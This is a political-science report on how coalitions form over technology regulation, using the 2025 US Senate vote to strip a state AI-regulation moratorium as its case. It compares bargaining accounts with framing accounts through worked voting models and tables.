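# Framing and Bargaining in the Coalition Politics of Technology Regulation, with AI Risk as the Test Case

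## What is in dispute and the terms it needs

When a government sets out to regulate a new technology, companies, legislators, advocacy groups and local officials take sides, and the sides often cut across party lines. Political scientists disagree about what brings such allies together. Early on 1 July 2025, for example, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill (Senate Press Gallery, 2025). Progressive Democrats such as Ed Markey of Massachusetts and conservative populists such as Josh Hawley of Missouri both voted for the amendment.

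One possible answer is that senators were protecting their own states' interests. Under the moratorium, states that kept enforcing their AI laws risked losing federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) gave the example of Tennessee, which might have had to stop enforcing its laws on deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations of people) and on AI in schools. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, sponsored the amendment. The other possible answer is that the moratorium's opponents had succeeded in defining what the vote was about. Markey presented it as a choice between children and local communities on one side and "Big Tech billionaires" on the other, and few senators want to be seen siding with billionaires.

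Both answers fit the vote, so the vote cannot decide between them.

### Coalitions, frames and issue definitions

A coalition consists of groups that coordinate to pass, block or change a policy, whether or not they agree on anything else. This definition excludes many of the 99 senators who voted to strike the AI moratorium, because they joined its opponents only at the roll call, when the result was no longer in doubt. The opponents who planned events and letters together did form a coalition. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, held a joint event with the attorneys general of their states two weeks before the vote. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and organisations from the conservative Heritage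 Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress among the opponents.

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that picks out some of its aspects and so suggests what the problem is, who caused it and what to do. Scholars use the word loosely. In *Framing and the health policy process*, a review of 52 articles, Koon, Hawkins and Mayhew (2016) found it applied to values, metaphors, arguments, whole ideologies and specific policy positions. Markey's statement is a frame in the narrower sense. It names a harm (to children and communities) and a culprit (the companies), and the remedy that follows is to leave the states free to act.

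An issue definition is the frame or frames that dominate a whole debate, as opposed to those one group uses. Baumgartner and Mahoney (2007), in *The Two Faces of Framing*, draw this distinction because no single advocate controls how everyone else understands an issue. Almost any proposal can be framed in several ways. A rule on transporting live animals concerns animal welfare, but also transport, public health, competitiveness and the division of powers between the European Union and its members. In another of their cases, an EU directive was meant to complete the single market in services, but critics fixed attention on "Polish plumbers" and other cheap labour arriving from the east, and that became the subject of the debate. Many lobbyists had surely tried other frames, so one group's clever slogan is poor evidence that the debate as a whole has shifted.

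### Interests, preferences and positions

An interest is what an actor ultimately wants, which for a firm is mainly profit. A preference is how the actor ranks the available policies, given its interest and its beliefs about the policies' effects. A position is what the actor publicly says it supports or opposes, and it may differ from the preference.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who championed the moratorium, shows how much these can differ. Suppose his interest was in American companies leading the world in AI, and he believed that a patchwork of state rules would slow them down. A long moratorium would then rank first among his preferences. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*, he agreed with Blackburn on a version that ran for five years instead of ten and exempted certain state laws, so he presumably ranked that version below the original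 and above no moratorium. The deal collapsed during the night of voting, and Cruz voted to strike his own measure, as MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill* reported.

Cruz may have changed his mind in those few hours, but it seems more likely that his ranking of the options stayed the same and his chances of winning changed. The roll call alone would suggest that he and Markey had similar preferences. Company endorsements of regulation are hard to interpret for the same reason. A firm may support a rule sincerely, because it would choose that rule anyway, or strategically, because it expects something worse.

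### The two accounts

On the fixed-interest account, actors enter a conflict knowing their interests and form coalitions by bargaining with one another. Moravcsik states this premise clearly in *Taking Preferences Seriously*, a 1997 article on international politics, where he writes that people define their interests "independently of politics" and then pursue them through exchange and collective action. His "preferences" are an actor's fundamental aims, so they correspond to interests as defined above. He distinguishes these aims from negotiating demands, which shift with the other side's tactics. The aims need not be material. A senator who cares about the authority of the states for its own sake has an interest in it, just as a software company has an interest in revenue.

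The account explains why allies can despise each other, since a trade requires only that each side gets something. It also explains why Blackburn and Cruz haggled over a number of years and a list of exemptions, as people do when they know what they want and cannot have all of it. The economists Stigler and Becker proposed in 1977 that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". Few political scientists would go that far, but holding goals constant forces the analyst to look for whatever changed in the actor's circumstances. Otherwise the analyst could explain any change of sides by saying that the actor simply came to want something else, which explains little.

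On the framing account, coalitions and conflicts depend mainly on how issues are defined and how actors come to understand their interests. The account starts from the premise that an actor's situation does not determine what the actor wants. Blyth (2003) argues in *Structures Do Not Come with an Instruction Sheet* that interests are much less fixed in advance than political scientists assume. Interests are even harder to work out when a technology is new, because there is no track record to show who will gain from which rule.

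According to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025), the Republicans who broke with their party over the moratorium argued that it would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights. But they also belonged to a party whose president wanted the bill, and many of them worry about competition with China. They hold all of these concerns sincerely, but the concerns support different votes. If the issue definition determines which concern the vote is about, and does so for many legislators at once, it sorts them into sides before anyone makes an offer. Koon and colleagues add that frames also mark some participants as legitimate and rule some responses out. Bargaining still goes on, but among parties and over options that the definition has already selected. In its strong form, then, the framing account accepts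 that politicians make deals but holds that the decisive step comes earlier, when the issue is defined.

### What a frame can change

"Framing changed the senator's vote" can mean at least three different things, and a little notation helps to keep them apart. Let an actor judge a policy *p* by adding up its expected effects on the aspects that matter to the actor, each multiplied by a weight:

V(*p*) = w₁e₁(*p*) + w₂e₂(*p*) + …

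Here e₁ is the effect the actor expects on one aspect, such as the American lead over China, and w₁ is the weight of that aspect in the decision. The actor supports the policy if V is above zero. For example, an imaginary populist senator is voting on a bill on preemption, meaning a federal law or order that overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject. She expects the bill to help against China (+4) and to leave children less protected (−3). With both weights at 1, V is +1 and she votes yes.

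A frame can change salience, the weight she gives to one aspect when she decides. After a month of news about chatbots and teenagers, her weight on children doubles, V falls to 4 − 6 = −2, and she votes no. Koon and colleagues similarly describe "emphasis frames" as dimensions of an issue that people weight when forming preferences.

A frame can also change her beliefs about what the policy will do. Suppose the weights stay at 1, but opponents persuade her that state laws hardly slow the companies down. The expected gain against China shrinks from +4 to +2, so V is −1 and she again votes no.

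Or it can change her goals. She comes to see the power of technology companies over ordinary life as bad in itself, whatever its effect on China or on children. This adds a new term to the sum, say −2, so V = 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, and she votes the same way as before but for a different kind of reason.

A bargaining theorist can accept that framing affects salience and beliefs without abandoning the theory. Manipulating salience is part of a lobbyist's job. One lobbyist Mahoney interviewed in Brussels, from a trade association fighting over EU chemicals regulation, talked to the Greens about testing the most dangerous substances first and to the left about two million jobs. Nothing suggests that the association's own goals changed between meetings. Any theory of choice under uncertainty also allows new information to change people's beliefs and so reorder their choices. Only a change of goals contradicts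 the premise that actors bring their interests to politics from outside. If political argument itself produces new goals, the bargaining theorist has mistaken an effect of politics for its cause. The two accounts conflict only on this point, so much of the evidence people offer for framing, such as a message that moved a vote, is compatible with both.

The division is less clear in practice. If an actor gives one aspect of an issue double weight for ten years, that is hard to distinguish from a new goal. One way to check is to remind the actor of the neglected aspects. The actor should return to the old ranking if someone had only steered their attention, but not if they have a new goal. Letting beliefs vary also weakens the bargaining theorist's explanation. If two companies that care equally about profit join opposite camps because they expect different effects from the same law, their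 differing beliefs explain the alliances and profit does not. The assumption of fixed interests can still hold, but it explains little.

### What would tell the accounts apart

Nobody can observe a goal directly, so the test has to rely on behaviour. An actor's stakes are what it stands to gain or lose from a policy, measured by the goals it started with.

If actors change their positions while their stakes stay the same, that favours the framing account, provided that they have learned nothing new about the policy's effects and the odds of winning have not shifted. These conditions are hard to meet. Cruz's vote does not meet them, because the deal had just fallen through.

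In the reverse case, the stakes change but positions do not. If the sponsors of a preemption bill dropped every threat to broadband money, a senator who opposed the bill to protect that money should soften, but one who opposed it as a gift to Big Tech would have no reason to. Unchanged opposition supports the framing account, though only moderately, because politicians also keep old positions out of habit or because they made promises.

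Quarrels among allies are another source of evidence, and probably the easiest to observe. Allies united by a bargain should fight over terms and shares, such as how strict the rule is, how long it lasts, and who gets an exemption. If a common frame holds them together, the more dangerous fights should be over what the problem is. Recent AI politics has examples of both. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described senators at odds over how far a safety bill should go, which looks like an argument about terms. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026) found a difference over what the problem is. Republican federal bills tend to regulate how companies develop and deploy the technology, while Democratic bills tend to target individuals who misuse it.

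Yet Hawley's bills have Democratic co-sponsors, including Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two men were still pressing for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026. If their parties do define the problem differently, that has not stopped them from working together. This is only mild evidence for the bargaining side, since two senators need not think as their parties do. Even a quarrel about "how far to go" can be ambiguous, because it may come from a disagreement about what the danger is. Someone who thinks the danger is deepfakes will say that a licensing scheme for large AI models goes too far. The reasons allies give each other are therefore better evidence than the demands they make.

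### Three blocs

This report uses three simplified blocs to work through these arguments. One bloc, the industry allies, wants few rules, preferably a single national set. Their real counterparts include the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who backed the 2025 moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) called that measure the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta.

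The progressives favour strict rules on companies. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants to ban the use of AI to set individual prices from personal data. The conservative populists distrust the same companies. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, joined more than 60 Trump allies in a letter asking for mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful systems before release. Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* reports that Casar and Bannon share worries about data centres, lost jobs and inequality, although their proposals have little in common.

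No bloc has a majority alone, but any two together do. Their exact sizes do not matter, because blocs of 45, 40 and 15 seats in a chamber of 100 can form the same winning pairs as blocs of 34, 33 and 33. All three pairs are recognisable in American politics. Industry allies and populists together make up much of the Republican Party. Progressives and populists both opposed the moratorium, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) notes that Democrats and some of Trump's own supporters also opposed his December 2025 order against state AI laws. The draft bill in that article, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, roughly resembles a deal between industry allies and advocates of strict rules. It would bar states from legislating on how companies build AI systems for three years, and in exchange would require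 the largest developers to publish safety plans and submit to independent audits every six months.

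## How coalitions form when interests are fixed

The Obernolte-Trahan draft joins industry allies to advocates of strict rules, but any two of the three blocs have enough votes to make a deal. A bargaining theorist should be able to work out from the blocs' interests and the chamber's rules which deals are possible and what each partner gets. Nobody has to change their mind for a deal to form. These theories explain several puzzling facts about regulation, such as why companies ask for it and why longtime opponents vote together.

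### Regulation as something industries buy

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it mainly serves them. Many economists had assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. The state can compel people, which no company can do, and an industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler thought that keeping out rivals was often worth more than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then claim a share of it. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

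Industries give politicians votes and resources, such as campaign money, in return for these favours. The people who bear the cost each lose too little to justify the effort of learning about the loss and organising against it. Stigler put the cost of oil import quotas to Americans at 5 billion dollars a year or more, and he was sure that informed voters would have rejected the quotas in a referendum. But voters seldom get a referendum on a single policy, and a politician who turns down ten large industries will face their determined opposition at the next election.

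Stigler's best evidence concerns trucks, which in the early 1930s were taking freight from the railways. American states set very different weight limits for trucks. Stigler reasoned that farmers who owned trucks would want high limits. Railways would want low ones, especially where they carried freight over short distances, because trucks competed best there. Data from the states matched both expectations. Limits were also higher where the roads were better. The three factors together accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

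Stigler's test of the fixed-interest account is fair because he inferred each group's interests from its economic position. If he had inferred the railways' interest from their lobbying, the theory could hardly have failed. But the finding about roads also fits the older view that regulation protects the public, since a government with that aim would allow heavy trucks on roads that could bear them. A second test, on which occupations won licensing laws early, was less successful, with more than half of the estimates statistically insignificant.

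A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the weaknesses of George Stigler's article "The Theory of Economic Regulation". The economist Sam Peltzman has defended a less absolute version, which accepts that a rule can do some good and still favour large firms (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but the cost of complying led many smaller banks to close or sell up. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers have attached it to his article ever since. Critics now accuse AI companies that ask for regulation of regulatory capture.

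Even within an industry, the firms that gain from regulation have to share the benefit. Under the oil quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent. Small firms had more influence in politics than in the market, so the large ones had to give them part of the benefit.

### How large a coalition grows

A coalition has a reason to stay small if every partner takes a share. When two of the three blocs pass a tax that takes 6 from the third, each gains 3. If they let the third bloc join them, nobody is left to tax. The political scientist William Riker built a theory on this idea in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). His size principle holds that people form coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger", as quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle*. Because the principle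 depends on what people believe, leaders who are unsure of their count will recruit a few spare votes as insurance.

Riker assumed that whatever the winners gain, the losers lose. Damiani (2026), in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, recounts that this assumption drew criticism before the book was published. The game theorist Martin Shubik, who refereed the manuscript for Yale University Press, thought Riker relied on it too heavily, although much of the analysis would hold without it. Oskar Morgenstern, one of the founders of game theory, found so many errors that he advised Princeton's press against publishing the book. Butterworth (1971), in *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions*, later challenged how Riker had derived the principle.

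Much regulation does not fit the size principle's assumption. If a law makes chatbots safer for children, an additional senator's support does not reduce what the others gain, so the sponsors have no reason to turn votes away. The governors and attorneys general who opposed the AI moratorium also had nothing to divide among themselves. The principle works better for benefits that supporters must divide, such as exemptions, subsidies or control of a new agency.

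### Dividing the gains among three blocs

If the blocs do have something to divide, Riker's principle suggests that two of them will take it, but it doesn't predict which two or how they will split it. Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, answered both questions by specifying who may make proposals and what happens when a proposal fails.

The deal has a total value of 1. In each round, one bloc proposes a division, and each bloc has a 1/3 chance of being the proposer. All three then vote, and two votes are enough to pass the proposal. If it fails, a new round begins. A share received one round later is worth 0.9 times as much, so the discount factor, δ, is 0.9.

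Each bloc weighs an offer against what it can expect if the proposal fails. Before a round begins, nobody knows who will propose and all three blocs are in the same position, so each expects 1/3 on average. An expected 1/3 in the next round is worth 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30 today, so a bloc will accept 0.30 and refuse anything less. The proposer needs only one partner, so it gives that partner 0.30, keeps 0.70 and leaves the third bloc with nothing. The proposer has no reason to wait, because waiting is worth only 0.30 to it as well.

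If proposers choose their partners at random, each bloc is equally likely to propose, be the partner or be left out, so its expected share is (0.70 + 0.30 + 0)/3 = 1/3, which matches the figure the argument started from. For a chamber of *n* equal members, where *n* is odd, *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* (Ali, Bernheim and Fan, 2019) gives the proposer's share as 1 − δ(*n* − 1)/(2*n*) and each partner's as δ/*n*, so the proposer always keeps more than half.

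The excluded bloc cannot credibly undercut the partner by offering its vote for 0.10. When the vote came, the bloc would do better to refuse the 0.10 and take its chances in a new round, which are worth 0.30. This calculation assumes that blocs treat every round alike and hold no grudges.

The same three blocs, with the same interests, can form any of the three pairs, depending on who gets to propose. The populists could side with the progressives in June and with the industry allies in December without changing their views. This matters for the dispute over framing because someone who saw only the votes might credit the switch to a new frame.

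Proposers do even better if everyone always knows one round ahead who will propose next. Suppose the progressives are proposing now and the populists will propose next. The industry allies can then hope only for a partner's share in the next round. If that share is 0.30, they will accept 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27 today. But the populists will also be able to offer only 0.27 on their turn, so the industry allies should expect no more than that and will accept 0.9 × 0.27 = 0.243 now. The same reasoning applies to every later round, so the partner's share falls to zero.

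Ali and colleagues do not believe that real proposers take everything, but they cite research that found committee chairs in Congress have much more influence than most members. Cruz chaired the committee that drafted the Senate's version of the AI moratorium, and even he had to make concessions to Blackburn.

### Trading votes

Legislators can also trade votes on one matter for votes on another. For example, provision A might create a large federal AI regulator, which the progressives want and the populists dislike as bureaucracy. Provision B might forbid political bias in chatbots, which the populists want and the progressives dislike as a limit on speech. The industry allies want neither provision.

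| | Progressives | Populists | Industry allies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | +6 | −2 | −2 | Fails, 1 to 2 |
| B alone | −2 | +6 | −2 | Fails, 1 to 2 |
| A and B together | +4 | +4 | −4 | Passes, 2 to 1 |

The trade works because each partner cares much more about its own provision than about the other's. It need not benefit the chamber as a whole. If each +6 were a +3, the progressives and the populists would still gain 1 each and pass the package, but the industry allies would lose 4, a net loss of 2 across the three blocs.

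Stigler likewise thought that the political system acts on many strong preferences of minorities and ignores everyone's weak preferences. Politicians cannot stay in office on the support of people who mildly object to oil quotas, farm subsidies and unnecessary shipyards, so it is safer for them to assemble a coalition of groups that each strongly want one thing.

Vote traders need a way to hold each other to the bargain. If the progressives get A in the spring, the populists must trust them to vote for B in the autumn, when the progressives will already have A and B will lower their payoff by 2. Putting both provisions into one bill solves that problem, but a rival offer can still break up the deal because the populists and the industry allies would both prefer B alone to the package.

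### Blocking without a trade

Stopping a bill takes much less agreement than passing one. Suppose a preemption bill is worth +5 to the industry allies, −1 to the progressives and −1 to the populists. The progressives and populists both vote no, and neither has to offer the other anything in return. They can disagree about what is wrong with the bill and what should replace it, as long as both prefer current law.

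European farmers opposed the trade agreement between the European Union and Mercosur, a South American bloc that includes Brazil, because they feared cheap imports, while environmental groups objected to Brazil's record on deforestation. Hamilton and De Bièvre (2025), in *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Policymakers*, analysed what both camps wrote on Twitter in France and Ireland and found little sign of active coordination. Each camp mostly pursued its own theme and borrowed the other's when that was useful. Farmers, for example, have a motive to talk about the Amazon because it makes their demand for protection from competitors look more legitimate.

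Hamilton and De Bièvre call this a de facto coalition. It hardly counts as a coalition under the definition used here, since the groups did not work together. Their shared opposition is also weak evidence that they could write a law together, because they would have to agree on what the law should do.

### Allies with different reasons

Two groups that want the same rule for different reasons can both support it without making a trade. Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, named this pattern after laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close for a day. Yandle, an economist, had reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He was surprised to find that some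 companies were afraid he would succeed in removing costly rules.

Moral campaigners give a rule a respectable public purpose, while well-organised businesses can offer the resources that politicians need to get elected. Yandle expected such rules to last because the groups that fought for them would lose from reform, but he thought the rules became vulnerable when circumstances changed. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, had long benefited from regulation that protected it. Then microwave and satellite technology opened new markets that the same regulation barred it from entering, and its protection became less valuable. A different policy now served the company's unchanged interest in profit.

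The theory is weak because it fits so many cases. Almost every rule has someone who profits from it and someone who approves of it on principle. Hamilton and De Bièvre object that the theory does not specify when the two groups will ally, when a politician will bring them together, and when they will ignore each other.

Hanegraaff, Pritoni and colleagues (2026), in *The Logic of Brokerage*, draw on a 2018 study by Jan Beyers and Iskander De Bruycker to describe alliances between business groups and non-governmental organisations as one-off affairs. Groups that normally disagree join forces to secure a particular policy on which their interests coincide. One risk is to their reputation, since members may resent the compromises their organisation makes or the allies it chooses. A bargaining theorist would expect such alliances to be short-lived and calculated.

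Groups also build ties with opponents who share none of their policy goals. Hanegraaff and colleagues surveyed almost 2,000 interest groups in seven European countries and found that over 40 percent spent time building networks with organisations whose interests conflicted with their own. This was more common among groups that sought insider positions across many issues, and less common among citizen groups. They propose that this happens because lobbying is a repeated game. Officials like people who can help them find a compromise, so a group may give ground on one law to keep its access when later laws are negotiated. The survey measured networking, which involves much less cooperation than a joint campaign, but it suggests that groups can have reasons to cooperate beyond their interests in the current bill.

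### Persuasion without new goals

Bargaining theorists can also account for persuasion. In Bernhagen and Bräuninger's model in *Structural Power and Public Policy*, a company knows how badly a proposed rule would hurt it, but the minister does not. The company has reason to exaggerate, so the minister needs some sign that it is telling the truth.

An expensive lobbying campaign can show a minister how much a rule would harm a company. Suppose she has promised to pass a rule that would cost the company either 10 or 2, she doesn't know which, and a campaign costs 3. The company would spend 3 only if it stood to lose 10, so when the minister sees a campaign, she can conclude that the harm is serious. She then drops the rule if the economic damage would hurt her more than breaking her promise. She changes her position because her beliefs have changed, though neither her goals nor the company's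 have. If a campaign cost only 1, the company might run one in either case, and she would learn nothing from it.

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-BENCH*, simulated bargaining and persuasion using AI agents that played governments, companies and regulators. The agents were based on public records of how the real ones had behaved, and they could propose joint action to partners of their choice. Across 15 laws and policies, the agents made 74 proposals. Fourteen of these came from pairs of agents that had independently approached each other, forming seven coalitions. The agents most often sought out partners that had what others needed, including China, the European AI Office and the chip company NVIDIA. Arguments had very little effect. In one run, on the American chip export controls of 2022, ten agents exchanged 270 pitches and none changed its stance.

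This is weaker evidence for fixed interests than it looks, because Le and colleagues had written each actor's objectives and red lines into the agents' instructions for the export-control case, so one would expect the agents to hold their positions. In a version with 13 agents, none of the 77 coalitions joined an American actor to a Chinese one. When new instructions required the agents to include a rival, 37 of 72 did. Public records also capture lobbying and lawsuits much better than private negotiations, where most bargaining happens.

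A simulation of this kind can work out what follows from a given set of interests, and it may reveal an alliance that an analyst had overlooked. Testing whether governments and companies really bargain that way requires comparing the results with actual cases. In one such comparison, the agents playing NVIDIA and Microsoft chose each other as partners in an American programme to give researchers computing power. Both companies contributed to the actual programme, but they were two of six firms that each made a separate commitment, and there is no record of a deal between them.

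Le and colleagues had to give the agents a policy and a set of interests before bargaining could start, and the mathematical models also take these as given. Baron and Ferejohn criticised earlier theorists for not explaining where the proposals that legislators vote on come from. Their own model explains how a proposer will divide the gains, but it begins with a known sum to divide. The vote trade likewise began with two provisions and a value of +6 for each sponsor. The theory doesn't explain why those two provisions came up for a vote, or how the populists knew that B was worth 6 to them. Railways in 1930 could count the freight they were losing to trucks, but a senator deciding on a licensing rule for AI systems that nobody has built yet has no such figures.

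## How changing the subject of a conflict changes the sides

Before bargaining starts, politicians fight over its subject, because people who disagree about one thing often agree about another. The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider put this at the centre of his theory of politics in *The Semisovereign People* (1960). A country has many more possible conflicts than it can fight at once, and each would divide people differently, so whoever chooses the conflict strongly influences who wins.

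Suppose 60 members of a 100-seat chamber want light rules for AI companies and 40 want strict ones. The 40 lose every vote on strictness. But suppose they also dislike the federal government overruling the states, and 30 of the 60 agree. If the 40 can turn a bill into a vote on states' rights, they win 70 to 30.

The losing side can also bring in people who were not taking part. *Punctuated Equilibrium* (Cairney 2011), a textbook chapter on why policies change, describes a contest between those who want to "socialize" a conflict and those who want to "privatize" it. A group that is winning in a small committee prefers to keep the conflict there. Its opponents have reason to seek a larger audience, since the newcomers may divide between the sides in different proportions.

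### Winning without changing anyone's mind

William Riker, who proposed the size principle, studied how politicians deliberately change the subject. He called this skill heresthetic and defined it as "structuring the world so you can win" (quoted in Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007, *Washington: The Real No-Spin Zone*). Unlike rhetoric, which is the art of persuasion, heresthetic changes the choice people face and leaves what they want alone. A politician might put proposals in a different order, add an alternative that splits the opposition, or raise a dimension of the issue (an aspect on which people can disagree) that nobody had been discussing.

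One of Riker's examples is Warren Magnuson, a Democratic senator from Washington State, who wanted to stop the Nixon administration from shipping nerve gas from Okinawa to the United States. The Pentagon dropped its first plan, which was to bring the gas in through Seattle, but Magnuson still fought to keep it away from the Northwest. He could not win by arguing that the gas was dangerous, because wherever it went, most senators would be relieved that it was not coming to their own state.

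So Magnuson changed his argument and told his colleagues that Nixon had ignored an earlier Senate resolution requiring the president to consult the Senate on matters concerning Okinawa and the peace treaty with Japan. Senators from states far from the route had little to fear from the gas, but like all senators they had a stake in the Senate's powers. Magnuson got enough votes to ban the shipment.

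Riker credited the new argument with the result after comparing this vote with votes on related matters. This evidence is indirect, since some senators may have disliked the shipment all along and welcomed a dignified reason to oppose it. He also picked a dozen cases in which a clever tactician had won, so they show only that reframing can work. Later research found that successful reframing is rare.

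Events sometimes change the subject of a conflict without anyone planning it. The US House of Representatives endorsed the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, in 1991 and voted against it a year later. Berry and colleagues recount that the political scientist Bryan Jones attributed the reversal to growing concern over the budget deficit. On his account, members wanted the same things as before but paid more attention to the cost. But a larger deficit also makes a given expense harder to afford, so the stakes may have changed too.

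Baumgartner and Mahoney cite Nils Ringe's study of the European Parliament's debates on cross-border company takeovers. The focus moved from the single market to workers' rights and a "level playing field", and members' voting patterns changed with it. The study fits Riker's theory well, although a link between arguments and votes does not prove that the arguments changed the votes.

### The same bloc on two sides

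A small change in salience can be enough to move a bloc from one side to the other. Suppose each policy is scored from 0 to 10 on two dimensions, how strict the rules on AI companies are and how much authority the states keep. The populists want (2, 10), meaning light rules and full state authority. A federal ban on state AI laws would produce (2, 0), which matches the strictness they want exactly but leaves the states no authority. Without a ban, states write their own laws and the result is (5, 10), which is stricter than the populists would like.

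A bloc's loss from a policy depends on how far the policy is from what the bloc wants:

Loss = (1 − w) × (distance on strictness)² + w × (distance on state authority)²

Here w, a number between 0 and 1, is the salience of state authority. The ban is 10 away from the populists' preferred position on state authority and matches it on strictness, so their loss under the ban is 10²w, or 100w. Having no ban is 3 away on strictness and matches on state authority, so their loss without one is 3²(1 − w), or 9(1 − w). The two losses are equal when 100w = 9 − 9w, which gives w = 9/109, or about 0.083. The populists support the ban when w is below that value and oppose it when w is above.

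Suppose the industry allies want (1, 0) and the progressives want (9, 8). The table gives each bloc's loss just below and just above the populists' threshold.

| | Wants | Ban, w = 0.05 | No ban, w = 0.05 | Ban, w = 0.10 | No ban, w = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry allies | (1, 0) | 0.95 | 20.2 | 0.9 | 24.4 |
| Populists | (2, 10) | 5 | 8.55 | 10 | 8.1 |
| Progressives | (9, 8) | 49.75 | 15.4 | 50.5 | 14.8 |

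At 0.05, the industry allies and the populists pass the ban. At 0.10, the populists join the progressives and defeat it. All three blocs have the same preferences in both cases, and neither the industry allies nor the progressives come close to switching sides.

The threshold is low only because the ban is so far from what the populists want on state authority. A sponsor can raise the threshold by offering a milder ban. If the states keep half their authority, the policy becomes (2, 5) and the populists' loss is 25w, so they abandon the ban only once w passes 9/34, or about 0.26. At w = 0.10, their loss is 2.5 under the milder ban and 8.1 under no ban, so they return to the industry allies. Ted Cruz's offer of exemptions to Marsha Blackburn during the real fight over state AI laws fits this model. When opponents make a proposal's weakness more salient, its sponsor can bargain to reduce that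 weakness.

### When no proposal beats all the others

If the blocs cared only about strictness, the populists would get their way. They prefer a strictness of 2, which lies between the industry allies' 1 and the progressives' 9. The industry allies and the populists would vote against anything stricter than 2, and the populists and the progressives would vote against anything laxer, so a proposal of 2 would beat every alternative.

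When a policy has two or more dimensions, usually no proposal beats all others. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models and Some Implications for Agenda Control*, showed how much this helps whoever sets the agenda. A series of majority votes can lead from almost any starting policy to almost any other, even one that every voter likes less than some available alternative. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved the same result under weaker assumptions about what voters want.

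The three blocs can get there in three votes. If both dimensions have equal weight, each bloc prefers the policy with the smaller sum of squared distances. The starting policy is (6, 4), and each later row is a new proposal that the chamber compares with the one before.

| Policy | Industry allies | Populists | Progressives | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) | 41 | 52 | 25 | Starting point |
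| (0, 4) | 17 | 40 | 97 | Industry allies and populists |
| (0, 10) | 101 | 4 | 85 | Populists and progressives |
| (8, 2) | 53 | 100 | 37 | Industry allies and progressives |

Every proposal wins by two blocs to one, yet all three blocs like the final policy less than the one they started with. They would vote unanimously to go back to (6, 4) if the person who sets the agenda allowed the vote.

The sequence works only if the blocs vote each time without considering later votes. Populists who foresaw the third vote would reject (0, 10) in the second, although it is almost exactly what they want, because (0, 10) would then lose to (8, 2), while (0, 4) would survive. More generally, Feld, Grofman and Miller showed in *Limits on Agenda Control* that it is much easier to lead a chamber towards the centre of the range of views than away from it, so they expect plausible agendas to end near the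 middle.

### Rules that hold the subject in place

Another reason legislatures seldom wander in this way is that their rules restrict what members can propose. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1979 that three kinds of rule can produce a stable result even where majority rule alone would not: a division of labour among committees, a jurisdiction for each committee, and limits on amendments.

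Suppose one committee handles strictness, another handles state authority, and no amendment may touch both. The chamber then settles each dimension separately, and the middle bloc wins on each. The middle position is 2 on strictness (the populists) and 8 on state authority (the progressives), so the policy is (2, 8). The industry allies and the progressives would both prefer (4, 5), but neither committee can put it to a vote because it changes both dimensions. Shepsle called this kind of result a structure-induced equilibrium.

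Riker replied that legislators choose the rules too. *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties*, a paper on party government in the House, calls this the most important criticism of Shepsle's approach. A majority that wants (4, 5) could rewrite the amendment rule or send the bill to a different committee. The choice of committee matters because, as King (1994) notes, jurisdiction can greatly affect the resulting policy. Still, Riker's reply probably proves less than it seems to, because members who break a rule to win today may need its protection tomorrow. Rules can therefore last a long time even if a majority could change them.

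Procedure can also determine how much attention an aspect of an issue gets. *Issue Advocacy and Interest-Group Influence* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2001) describes a campaign by clinical social workers who wanted Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, to pay them again for mental health care in nursing homes. Congressional staff admitted that the law had probably excluded the social workers by mistake. Even psychologists and psychiatrists, who competed for the same work, agreed that care could suffer.

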